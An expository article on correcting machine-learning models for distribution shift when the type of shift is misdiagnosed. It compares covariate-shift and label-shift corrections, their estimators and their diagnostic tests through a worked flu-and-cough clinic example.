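# Correcting for distribution shift when the type of shift has been misdiagnosed

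## Types of distribution shift and the correction each one calls for

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is applied to. For example, a clinic might train a pneumonia detector on a year of chest X-rays and then use it during a winter epidemic, or a lender might score applicants in a region where it has never lent before. The usual guarantees of machine learning assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution, so a model that did well in testing can do badly when they don't. Researchers have developed several ways to adapt a model to a new population. Many of these work without new labels by making an assumption about which part of the data has changed.

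The model predicts a label y from an input x, such as an X-ray or a loan application. We consider two distributions over pairs (x, y): the source distribution p_s, which supplied the labelled examples used for training, and the target distribution p_t, on which the model now runs. Inputs from p_t usually come without labels because labelling costs more than collecting inputs, as when a doctor has to read scans from a new hospital. The baseline that any correction has to beat is the uncorrected model, which is the source-trained model used as it is.

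Unlabelled target data alone cannot determine how the model should change. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024) give the example of labels being swapped. The inputs would look exactly as before, but the model would be wrong wherever it had been right. Tasche (2026) states more generally in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that nobody can meaningfully predict the target's labels, or even their frequencies, without some assumption about the shift.

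### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The term p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, which a probabilistic classifier is trained to estimate. The term p(y) gives the class frequencies, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

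Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. Suppose we train a model in a town of mostly young people to estimate patients' risk of a future illness from their present health, then use it in a town of mostly old people. The mix of patients is different, but a patient in a given state of health faces the same risk in both towns.

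Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. In a flu outbreak more people have flu, but flu still produces the same coughs and fevers. p(y|x) also changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists many other names for label shift, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change".

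Concept shift is a change in the relation p(y|x), often because the meaning of the label has changed. 1Cademy's *Concept Shift* gives the example of psychiatrists, who have revised their diagnostic criteria over the decades, so the same patient could receive a different diagnosis in two different years. Label shift also alters p(y|x), so González and colleagues keep the term "concept shift" for cases in which p(x|y) changes as well. A formula can correct for label shift because the change in p(y|x) follows entirely from the class frequencies. No general formula exists for concept shift, since p(y|x) may change in any way, and the remedy is to collect target labels or find out from another source how the definition changed.

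Real populations can also differ in several of these respects at once. But covariate shift and label shift are still the most popular assumptions, according to Tasche, and each has an exact correction.

### Importance weighting for covariate shift

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the best prediction rule may still need to change even when p(y|x) is the same in the source and target populations. A fitted model only approximates p(y|x), and training on finite data favours a simple function that fits well where source inputs are common.

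Shimodaira proposed the standard remedy in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. During training, the loss on each source example (the penalty for a wrong prediction) counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

so that an input three times as common in the target counts three times. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, write out why this works. The average weighted loss in the source is an integral of

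[p_t(x) / p_s(x)] · loss · p_s(x) · p_s(y|x)

over all x and y. The two copies of p_s(x) cancel, leaving loss · p_t(x) · p_s(y|x). Under covariate shift p_s(y|x) equals p_t(y|x), so the integral is the average loss in the target. Only that last substitution uses the assumption. The cancellation has a condition of its own: every kind of input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, since no weight can stand in for examples that do not exist.

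Suppose 80% of source patients are under fifty and 20% are over, while in the target the shares are 40% and 60%. The weights are then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for older ones. If a model errs on 5% of younger and 20% of older patients, its source error is 8%. Weighting gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%, which is its error in the target.

With two age groups, the ratio can be found by counting, but with images or long medical records it is a function on a space of thousands of dimensions and has to be estimated. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its odds into a ratio. Other methods match the averages of many features or minimise a distance between the reweighted source and the target. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) adds less statistical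 ways to obtain the weights, including a simulator, domain knowledge and a known change in sampling policy. The last is the most convenient, because a hospital that has deliberately doubled its intake of older patients knows its weights without estimating them. Kimura and Hino note that estimated weights can be unstable in small samples, and the proof above covers only the true weights.

### Prior reweighting for label shift

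The correction for label shift can leave the model alone and act on its outputs. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. In the source, p(x|y) equals p_s(y|x) · p_s(x) / p_s(y). In the target it equals p_t(y|x) · p_t(x) / p_t(y). Label shift makes the two expressions equal, and solving for the target probability gives

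p_t(y|x) = [p_s(x) / p_t(x)] · [p_t(y) / p_s(y)] · p_s(y|x)

The first bracket is the same for every class, so rescaling the results to sum to one cancels it. The correction therefore multiplies each class probability from the source model by the class ratio w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y), then divides by the total over all classes. The same ratios can be used for retraining. Under label shift, p_t(x, y) = w(y) · p_s(x, y), so weighting every source example by the ratio for its class turns the source loss into the target loss.

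This method doesn't require estimating a density over inputs. A problem with ten classes needs only ten numbers, however large the images are, which is much of the method's appeal. But adjusting the model's outputs is exact only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they are correct for the source distribution.

Sometimes the ratios can be calculated from known class frequencies. In a case-control study, researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so p_s(y) is one half for each class. If a public health agency knows that 2% of the target population has the disease, the ratios are 0.04 for the sick and 1.96 for the healthy. More often, the target frequencies are unknown.

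### Estimating the class ratios without target labels

Lipton and colleagues start from a classifier f that outputs a class for each input. Its prediction depends on x alone, and under label shift the inputs within a class look the same in source and target. It follows that f makes the same mistakes at the same rates within each class. Let C be the confusion matrix measured on labelled source data, with C_ij the share of all source examples for which f predicts class i and the true class is j. Let μ_i be the share of target inputs for which f predicts i. Then each prediction rate in the target is a weighted sum over the true classes,

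μ_i = Σ_j C_ij · w_j, or in matrix form μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

The user can measure both μ and C. The solution requires that every target class also appears in the source and that C is invertible, which it is not when f cannot distinguish some classes. If these conditions hold, the classifier may be biased or badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues found precursors of the estimator in 1960s epidemiology, where the problem was to recover a disease rate from an imperfect screening test.

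Take a pneumonia detector and a source in which 10% of patients are ill. Suppose the detector flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The shares of all source patients are then:

| | Truly ill | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.81 |

In January the detector flags 31% of patients, so μ = (0.31, 0.69). The equations 0.08 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.31 and 0.02 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.69 give w₁ = 3 and w₀ ≈ 0.78, so pneumonia has risen from 10% to 30% of patients. With two classes, the "adjusted classify and count" method, which González and colleagues describe, is a shortcut. It subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which here gives (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

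If the source model gives a patient a 40% chance of pneumonia, multiplying by the ratios yields 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for ill and 0.6 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47 for healthy. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 72% chance of pneumonia. A doctor who treats above 50% would treat this patient in January but would not have before.

The division also magnifies sampling error. With 100 target patients, the flagged share of 31% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which becomes 6.6 points on the disease rate after dividing by 0.7. For a poor detector whose two rates differ by only 0.2, the same error would become 23 points. Li, Han and Ma (2026) show in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* that such noise also affects predictions that use the estimates. With 100 examples from each population, they used estimated ratios to build sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. The sets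 contained it less often than that, even though the estimates were unbiased.

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the model's probabilities instead of its hard decisions. It starts from the source class frequencies, corrects every target prediction with them, averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats until the numbers settle. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. To compare it with the confusion matrix, they trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with other class frequencies. Averaged over ten runs, some of the results were:

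| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, confusion matrix | Accuracy, true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

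Both methods recovered most of the available gain from fairly rough estimates, and did almost no harm when the frequencies had not changed. The estimates tend to err towards the 50% found in the training data. The confusion matrix estimates probably do so because Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the training set, where a network looks more accurate than it is. Lipton and colleagues compute it on held-out source data.

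Researchers still disagree somewhat about which estimator to prefer. Li and colleagues call the confusion-matrix approach the most widely adopted, because its consistency does not depend on calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) cites earlier comparisons in which EM was clearly more accurate with a calibrated classifier. These positions are compatible because EM is the better choice when the user can calibrate the model well on source data, while the confusion matrix is safer when the user has only black-box access. Both methods assume that the shift is label shift.

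### Invariance penalties

A different family of methods changes what the model learns instead of reweighting its data. The worry here is an unstable feature, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays, which predicts the label in the source and may predict nothing elsewhere. An invariance penalty is an extra term in training that makes some quantity alike across domains, a domain being any one population or site. Write z for the internal features that the model computes from x. One common version minimises

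source loss + λ · distance between p_s(z) and p_t(z)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. This version needs only unlabelled target inputs. Another version uses several labelled source domains and penalises the variance of the model's loss across them, so that the model cannot do well in one hospital at the expense of another. In both cases the user hopes to end up with features that work in a population the model has not learned from. Theory gives the hope some footing: work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of shift, and a smaller shift between the features should lower such a bound. If p(z) and p(y|z) both agree across source and target, a predictor built on z has exactly the same error in each. The penalty on p(z) enforces only the first of these equalities, and the user has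 to assume the second.

### The argument from causal direction

Choosing between the two reweighting formulas requires a reason to believe that one conditional distribution did not change, and the usual reason is causal. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. In their example, the machinery that splices genetic transcripts may be much the same across species even though the genomes differ. If the inputs cause the label, the mechanism is p(y|x), and a new mix of inputs gives no reason to expect it to change, so the shift is a covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, the mechanism is p(x|y), and the same reasoning leads to label shift. Recognizing handwritten digits is an example of the second case, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and diagnosing a disease from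 its symptoms is another. Forecasting a patient's future health from present health belongs to the first case, because it predicts an effect from its cause.

The argument supports a good default, but people often conclude too much from it. Causal direction indicates which two factors can vary separately, but not which of them changed. When diseases cause symptoms, a change in the inputs may come from a change in p(y) or from a new scanner that alters p(x|y), so Schölkopf and colleagues include a step for deciding which has happened. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also observes that covariate shift can hold even when the label causes the input, if the input determines the label completely. The Pennsylvania slides list driving by day and by night as covariate shift, although the objects on the road cause the camera image. In that case, p(y|x) stays fixed because the image leaves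 little doubt about what it shows.

The direction of causation also matters for invariance. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that when the label causes the inputs, it is useless to try to predict the label only from its causes, because none of them are among the inputs. That approach is otherwise a natural way to seek invariance, on the ground that causal relations are the same everywhere.

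In many datasets, some features help to cause the label and others result from it. A patient's record may hold age and smoking history, which help to cause pneumonia, as well as cough and fever, which result from it. Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that no hidden variable influences both the features and the label. Lipton and colleagues write that if one does, neither covariate shift nor label shift holds, though label shift may still be a good enough approximation for samples of realistic size.

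## How the same unlabelled data support two opposite corrections

Suppose a clinic predicts flu only from whether a patient coughs. In the source data, 10% of patients have flu. Coughs occur in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others, so 8% of all patients cough and have flu, and 18% cough without having it, for a total of 26% who cough. The probability of flu is therefore 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31 for a patient who coughs and 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03 for one who doesn't.

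Some months later, 50% of the patients cough, and nobody has tested them for flu. Lipton and colleagues also use coughing, without numbers, to show how assuming covariate shift can go wrong in an epidemic. The numerical example here shows that assuming label shift can go wrong too.

### One cough rate, two estimates of flu

Perhaps an outbreak has begun, and more people have flu but it causes coughing as often as before. This is a label shift. If π is the share of patients with flu, the share who cough is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), which equals 0.5 when π = 0.5. Half the patients would then have flu, and a coughing patient would have it with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80.

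Or perhaps the clinic has changed its booking rules and now keeps half its appointments for people with a cough, whatever the cause. It then sees more coughing patients, but they are the same sort of people as before, so P(flu|cough) stays at 0.31 and the shift is a covariate shift. Under covariate shift, prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) is the average of the source model's probabilities over the target inputs (Tasche, 2022, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*). Here it is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.03, or about 17%.

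Both calculations are standard. González and colleagues tested the averaging method, under the name "probabilistic classify and count", alongside the adjusted count that gives 50% here, and found no method that was robust to every type of shift they simulated. Per 1,000 target patients, the two explanations imply:

| | Cough, flu | Cough, no flu | No cough, flu | No cough, no flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
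| Label shift (outbreak) | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Covariate shift (new booking rules) | 154 | 346 | 14 | 486 |

Each row contains 500 patients who cough, and that is all the clinic can observe.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the clinic diagnoses flu whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. With the source probabilities it never does so, since even a coughing patient has only a 31% chance. Importance weighting doesn't alter this. It gives each coughing patient in the source a weight of 0.5 / 0.26 ≈ 1.9, but the weight is the same with or without flu, so the estimated chance of flu among them is still 31%. Prior reweighting raises the chance to 80%, and the clinic then diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs. The error rates follow from the counts above:

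| | Unchanged rule: nobody has flu | Label-shift rule: everyone who coughs has flu |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift is true | 50% | 20% |
| Covariate shift is true | 17% | 36% |

Correcting for label shift cuts the error from 50% to 20% if there is an outbreak, but more than doubles the error if only the booking rules have changed. Leaving the model unchanged isn't neutral either, because in this example it amounts to assuming covariate shift.

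Which mistake reduces accuracy more depends on the cough rate. At a cough rate of 50%, wrongly keeping the old rule lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, and wrongly adopting the new one lowers it by 19. At 40%, the losses would be about 13 and 15 points, so wrongly adopting the new rule would be the larger mistake. The kinds of error differ as well. During an outbreak, the old rule misses every case of flu, whereas the label-shift rule, wrongly applied, mostly produces false alarms. Suppose a clinic minds missed cases and false alarms equally and is sure that one of the two explanations is true. At a cough rate of 50%, it should correct for label shift if it thinks an outbreak is at least 39% likely. It has to estimate that probability from something other than the cough rate, such as laboratory reports or its own booking records.

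*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for importance weighting. Some pairs of tasks are indistinguishable given the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

The target in the cough example has four unknowns, the shares of patients with each combination of cough and flu. They must add up to one, and the cough rate fixes one more relation between them, so finding all four takes two more equations. Assuming label shift provides two by holding the cough rates at 80% with flu and 20% without. Assuming covariate shift provides two different ones by holding the flu rates at 31% with a cough and 3% without. If the clinic assumes neither, the flu prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%.

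The same holds for any kind of input. The joint distribution p_t(x, y) is the product of p_t(x) and p_t(y|x), and unlabelled data give information only about p_t(x). Every choice of p_t(y|x) fits those data equally well, so p_t(x, y) is not identifiable without an assumption about the shift. With a larger sample, the clinic could be more certain that 50% of its patients cough, but it would know no more about how many have flu.

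Both explanations may also be false. Wildfire smoke could cause more patients without flu to cough and change nothing else. Prevalence would still be 10%, and P(flu|cough) would fall to 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. The covariate-shift estimate of prevalence, 17%, would be too high, and the label-shift estimate, 50%, much too high. The unchanged rule would misclassify 10% of patients and the label-shift rule 44%.

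Unchanged inputs don't rule out a shift either, as the example of swapped labels showed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, make the same point about estimates of a model's performance. They propose a narrower assumption, sparse joint shift, under which only the labels and a few features can change.

Fitting a model that includes both types of shift does not avoid the choice, because many combinations of the two fit the target inputs equally well. Suppose we weight each source patient by a factor a if they cough, multiplied by a factor b if they have flu. Covariate shift is the case b = 1, and label shift is the case a = 1, which here requires b = 9. For every b, there is some a that makes exactly half the weighted patients cough, matching the target. For example, b = 3 gives a prevalence of 32% and P(flu|cough)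 of 57%, and still fits the target inputs perfectly.

Software will still return an answer if it has a rule for breaking ties. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, notes that a penalty can select one solution but "cannot supply the missing information". In the cough example, a penalty that selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared logarithms of a and b would give a prevalence of about 21%, but that choice would rest on the penalty rather than on evidence about flu.

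Choi also tested using such estimates to predict a range of values that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. All versions used the estimated shift to weight the data that set the width of the range, and some also used it to adjust the model's predicted probabilities. In a simulation where the assumed family of shifts was correct and the inputs were informative, adjusting the probabilities shortened the ranges by about 30% on average, and they still contained the answer at close to the intended rate. When the inputs revealed little about the change in the outcome, the adjusted ranges could miss the answer much more often than intended. Choi calls it an open problem to decide whether to adjust when only source labels and target inputs are available.

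### The model's accuracy is unknown too

Knowing the uncorrected model's accuracy would help the clinic, but measuring it is no easier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable exactly when the data and the assumption together leave only one possible p_t(y|x).

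The proof starts with two versions of p_t(y|x), A and B, that both fit the available data. If a classifier predicts "no flu" wherever flu is more likely under A than under B, and "flu" wherever it is less likely, its error must be higher under A than under B, so the data cannot determine its error. The clinic's unchanged rule is such a classifier. It predicts "no flu" for everyone, and flu is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift both for patients who cough (80% against 31%) and for those who don't (20% against 3%). The rule's error is 50% under label shift and 17% under covariate shift.

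The problem remains when the inputs are more detailed. In another example from Garg and colleagues, the input is a continuous measurement with a bell-shaped distribution for each of two classes, and the target inputs are a mixture of the same two bell curves in new proportions. Label shift would produce exactly this pattern, but covariate shift is also compatible with it and implies different error rates. A statistician might reasonably judge label shift more plausible, because under covariate shift the match with the original curves would be a coincidence.

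Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This is too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the two terms of the difference can cancel. In the cough example, the unchanged rule has a lower error under covariate shift than under label shift, and the reverse is true of the label-shift rule, so the difference has opposite signs for the two rules. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose error differs.

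Estimates of accuracy from unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that chooses a confidence threshold on source data and predicts target accuracy as the share of target inputs above it. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across image and text benchmarks, which is good evidence that it works on similar shifts. But the method uses only the inputs and the model's confidence, so it would give the same estimate for the clinic with an outbreak and the clinic with new booking rules. Garg and colleagues accept that it must fail on some shifts.

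### Why covariate shift fits any inputs that the source covers

Covariate shift is the harder of the two assumptions to contradict. Unlabelled target data cannot rule it out if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Multiplying the target input distribution p_t(x) by the source's p_s(y|x) gives a valid joint distribution that has the observed inputs and satisfies covariate shift by construction, as Tasche shows in the 2026 paper on factorizable joint shift. If a clinic finds its unlabelled target data consistent with covariate shift, this consistency is therefore no evidence that covariate shift occurred.

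Label shift is more restrictive because it requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the source classes. In our example, the cough rate therefore has to lie between 20% and 80%. If 90% of patients coughed, the equation for π would give 117%, and the clinic would know that something other than the frequency of flu had changed. Tests of label shift use this restriction, but a rate of 50% would pass even if the cause were smoke or booking rules.

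Like importance weighting, this argument applies only within the range of the source data, because p_s(y|x) is undefined outside it. Even within that range, a true assumption may not be enough to learn from a finite sample. Ben David and colleagues show that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning unless the two input distributions are also similar and some classifier available to the learner does well on both.

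Whether covariate shift holds also depends on which features the model uses. Suppose the chance of flu given both cough and fever is the same in source and target, but more of the coughing patients in the target have a fever. If fever makes flu more likely, P(flu|cough) rises, so p(y|x) changes for a model that uses only cough. In his 2022 paper, Tasche proves that covariate shift is guaranteed to still hold after the features are reduced only if the reduced features keep all the information about the label that the full set had. Replacing the inputs with a classifier's yes-or-no output usually fails this condition. Label shift still holds after this replacement, so the confusion-matrix method can work with hard decisions, while the estimate for covariate shift needs good probabilities from the full inputs.

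Knowledge of how the data arose can justify assuming covariate shift. The new booking rules select patients by their recorded features alone, so covariate shift follows, even though flu causes coughs, which is the usual reason to assume label shift. Tasche remarks that in some applications of this kind, covariate shift is the only reasonable assumption.

### When both assumptions hold at once

The two corrections agree if the input fully determines the label. González and colleagues give an example in which positive and negative cases lie in separate, non-overlapping ranges of numbers. Changing the class frequencies doesn't change the distribution within each range, p(x|y), or the label for each number, p(y|x). To keep the types of shift separate, they use "covariate shift" only for cases in which p(x|y) changes.

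Overlap matters because prior reweighting leaves p(y|x) unchanged only if all the classes possible at x have the same ratio w(y). When there are two classes and their frequencies have changed, one ratio is above 1 and the other below, so p(y|x) stays the same only if every input belongs to one class with certainty. With more classes, those whose frequencies changed by the same factor may overlap.

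In such cases *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends methods based on label shift, since they have fewer quantities to estimate. Few real inputs determine the label completely, but the closer they come to doing so, the smaller the difference between the two corrections. Suppose the clinic replaces the cough with a test that is positive in 99% of flu cases and 1% of other patients, and half of the target patients test positive. Prevalence is then 50% under label shift and 46% under covariate shift, compared with 50% and 17% using the cough. With either correction, the clinic would also diagnose flu in exactly the patients who test positive.

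## Testing the type of shift before correcting for it

A clinic whose cough rate has risen from 26% to 50% needs to find out whether its patient population has really changed and, if so, how. A modest number of unlabelled patients will usually show whether the population has changed, but finding out how requires additional features or target labels.

### Detecting a change without target labels

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. It measures the difference between them and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the distributions were equal. The user rejects equality when the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, which is the false alarm rate. The test's power is the probability of rejecting equality when the distributions differ.

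With a yes-or-no feature such as coughing, the clinic only has to compare two rates. If the true cough rate were still 26%, the rate among 100 new patients would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a rate of 50% would be more than five standard errors away. With images or long records, users can compare the samples using a kernel, which measures the similarity between pairs of examples, or train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and check whether it does better than chance.

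Tests on raw inputs lose power as the number of features grows. Black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced alongside their estimator of the class ratios, avoids this by comparing the model's predictions in the two samples. If the shift is a label shift and the confusion matrix is invertible, the predictions have the same distribution exactly when the class frequencies are the same. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the 5s from one set of 20,000 images and compared a small neural network's outputs on that set with its outputs on an unaltered one. With half of the 5s missing, this test had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves, and training the network for longer increased the test's power further.

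A rejection doesn't identify which type of shift occurred. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels is unchanged, the distribution of predictions is too, so a difference in the predictions' distribution means that the joint distribution has changed. But any shift that affects the predictions can cause such a difference, and the clinic could get the same p-value from an outbreak, new booking rules or wildfire smoke. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting for label shift only when a shift is likely to have occurred, since the correction might damage a classifier that needs none. This protects a user who faces no shift, but a different type of shift can also lead to a rejection, and the user would then apply the wrong correction.

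A rejection also doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studied this using tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. The paper compared 15 existing detectors with a new one on 14 datasets, setting each detector to raise a false alarm on about 5% of unshifted batches. On seven of the datasets, the shift raised accuracy or lowered it by less than five percentage points. A kernel test still gave an alarm practically every time on five of these seven, and black-box shift detection did so on a dataset of incomes where accuracy had risen by 9 points. The new detector had the best balance between correctly giving an alarm and correctly giving none, but it too gave an alarm more than 90% of the time on two of the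 seven.

### Checking whether label shift fits the inputs

Label shift restricts what the target inputs can look like, which makes a more specific test possible. Lipton and colleagues describe one in an appendix. The user reweights the source examples by the estimated class ratios w(y) and compares their inputs with the target inputs. Their measure of the difference is

‖ (1/n) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(φ(x′ⱼ), ·) ‖²

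where the first sum runs over n labelled source examples and the second over m target inputs, φ extracts features from an input, and k is a kernel. If label shift holds, this quantity should be no larger than sampling error can explain.

The test has no power when cough is the only feature. The estimated ratios are 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for flu and 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for no flu, so the weighted share of source patients who cough is 5 × 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.18 = 0.5. This matches the target rate because the clinic chose the ratios to reproduce it, and the clinic could do the same for any cough rate between 20% and 80%. The same problem arises with more classes if the user compares only the predicted classes that went into the confusion-matrix estimate. There are then as many ratios as rates to match, so the fit is perfect unless some ratio comes out negative. A useful fit test has to compare something that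 the estimate did not use.

Suppose the clinic also records fever, which in the source affects 70% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. The cough rate implies that half the target patients have flu, so under label shift, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% of them should have a fever. If only 25% do, the fever rate implies that (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 25% have flu. This contradicts the estimate from the cough rate, so label shift cannot be right.

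Sampling error is unlikely to explain the conflict, even in a small sample. Flu raises the frequency of both symptoms by 60 points, so under label shift the cough rate must exceed the fever rate by 10 points, whatever the prevalence of flu. The observed gap is 25 points. If the two symptoms occur independently among patients with flu and among those without, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points in a sample of 100. The observed gap is then 2.7 standard errors above the 10 points required under label shift.

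The clinic still doesn't know what happened. If the new booking rules, which select patients by cough alone, were the only change, about 20% of patients would have a fever. If smoke were the only change, 16% would. A rate of 25% could mean that an outbreak raised flu to 25% of patients while smoke caused the remaining coughs, but other combinations could also produce it. Covariate shift also remains possible, as it does for any inputs that the source covers. The result is therefore a reason to avoid prior reweighting, but it doesn't justify importance weighting.

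A fever rate of 40% would not have proved label shift either, even if every combination of symptoms had occurred at the predicted rate. Suppose a second virus has arrived that causes coughs and fevers as often as flu does. If 10% of patients have flu and another 40% have the new virus, their symptoms exactly match those of an outbreak in which 50% have flu. The fit test passes, but the label-shift estimate of flu is five times too high. The same combinations could also appear if the clinic had started selecting patients by both symptoms in a particular way, and then about 27% of patients would have flu.

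Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) turn the idea into a formal test in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*. They reduce each input to a score, such as the model's predicted probability, and find the mixture of the two source classes whose score distribution is closest to the target's. The remaining distance measures how badly label shift fits. The p-value is the share of datasets simulated under label shift whose distance is at least as large as the observed one. (Their printed algorithm reverses this inequality.) The test checks only whether the distribution of scores within each class is the same in source and target, which is all that their estimator of prevalence needs.

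In their simulations, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% while the scores of the negative class moved by varying amounts. The test rejected label shift about 5% of the time when it held, and usually rejected it when it didn't. But the test's power dropped again when the negatives in the target had the same scores as the positives in the source. In this extreme version of the second virus example, a mixture with 100% positives fits perfectly, so a user would accept label shift and estimate a prevalence of 100% instead of 60%.

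### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

Nguyen and colleagues also tested which types of shift their detector could find without labels for the new data. The detector briefly retrains part of the model to change its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labelled source examples. This is easier when the new batch is unlike the source, so the detector reports a shift when the loss on the labelled examples is unusually low.

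On ten datasets, they created two artificial shifts. For label shift, they resampled the classes in new proportions and left the inputs within each class alone. For concept shift, they permuted the labels and left the inputs untouched. They scored detection by the probability that the detector ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. Some of the results were:

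| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Diabetes Readmission | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 77 points |

Concept shift lowered the model's accuracy by between 52 and 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the ten datasets the detection score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. No other detector that uses only inputs could have done better on those nine, because the inputs were the same with and without the shift. The exception was Covertype, where the way Nguyen and colleagues sampled the batches also changed the inputs slightly.

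The results for label shift are less predictable from theory. The detector scored 0.92 or more on seven datasets, even though these shifts hardly affected accuracy. It missed label shift on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission because the classes there have such similar inputs that changing their proportions barely changes the overall input distribution. On the tenth dataset, the score was already 0.88 without any shift, so it gave little evidence either way. Each result rests on only two random seeds, but the pattern agrees with the algebra of the cough example. Failing to detect a shift is therefore weak evidence against label shift when the features hardly separate the classes, and no evidence against a pure concept shift.

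### Using target labels to test each part of the distribution

With some labelled target examples, a user can test the conditional distributions directly. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) presents DetectShift, a framework that combines tests of whether each of p(x, y), p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) is the same in source and target.

The framework measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the target of log(p_t/p_s). It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For the conditional distributions, it averages the divergence over the target's inputs or classes. The total then splits in two ways:

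KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

For the clinic, with cough as the only feature, the exact values are:

| Cause | Total | p(x) | p(y\|x) | p(y) | p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0 |
| New booking rules (covariate shift) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Smoke (neither) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.16 |

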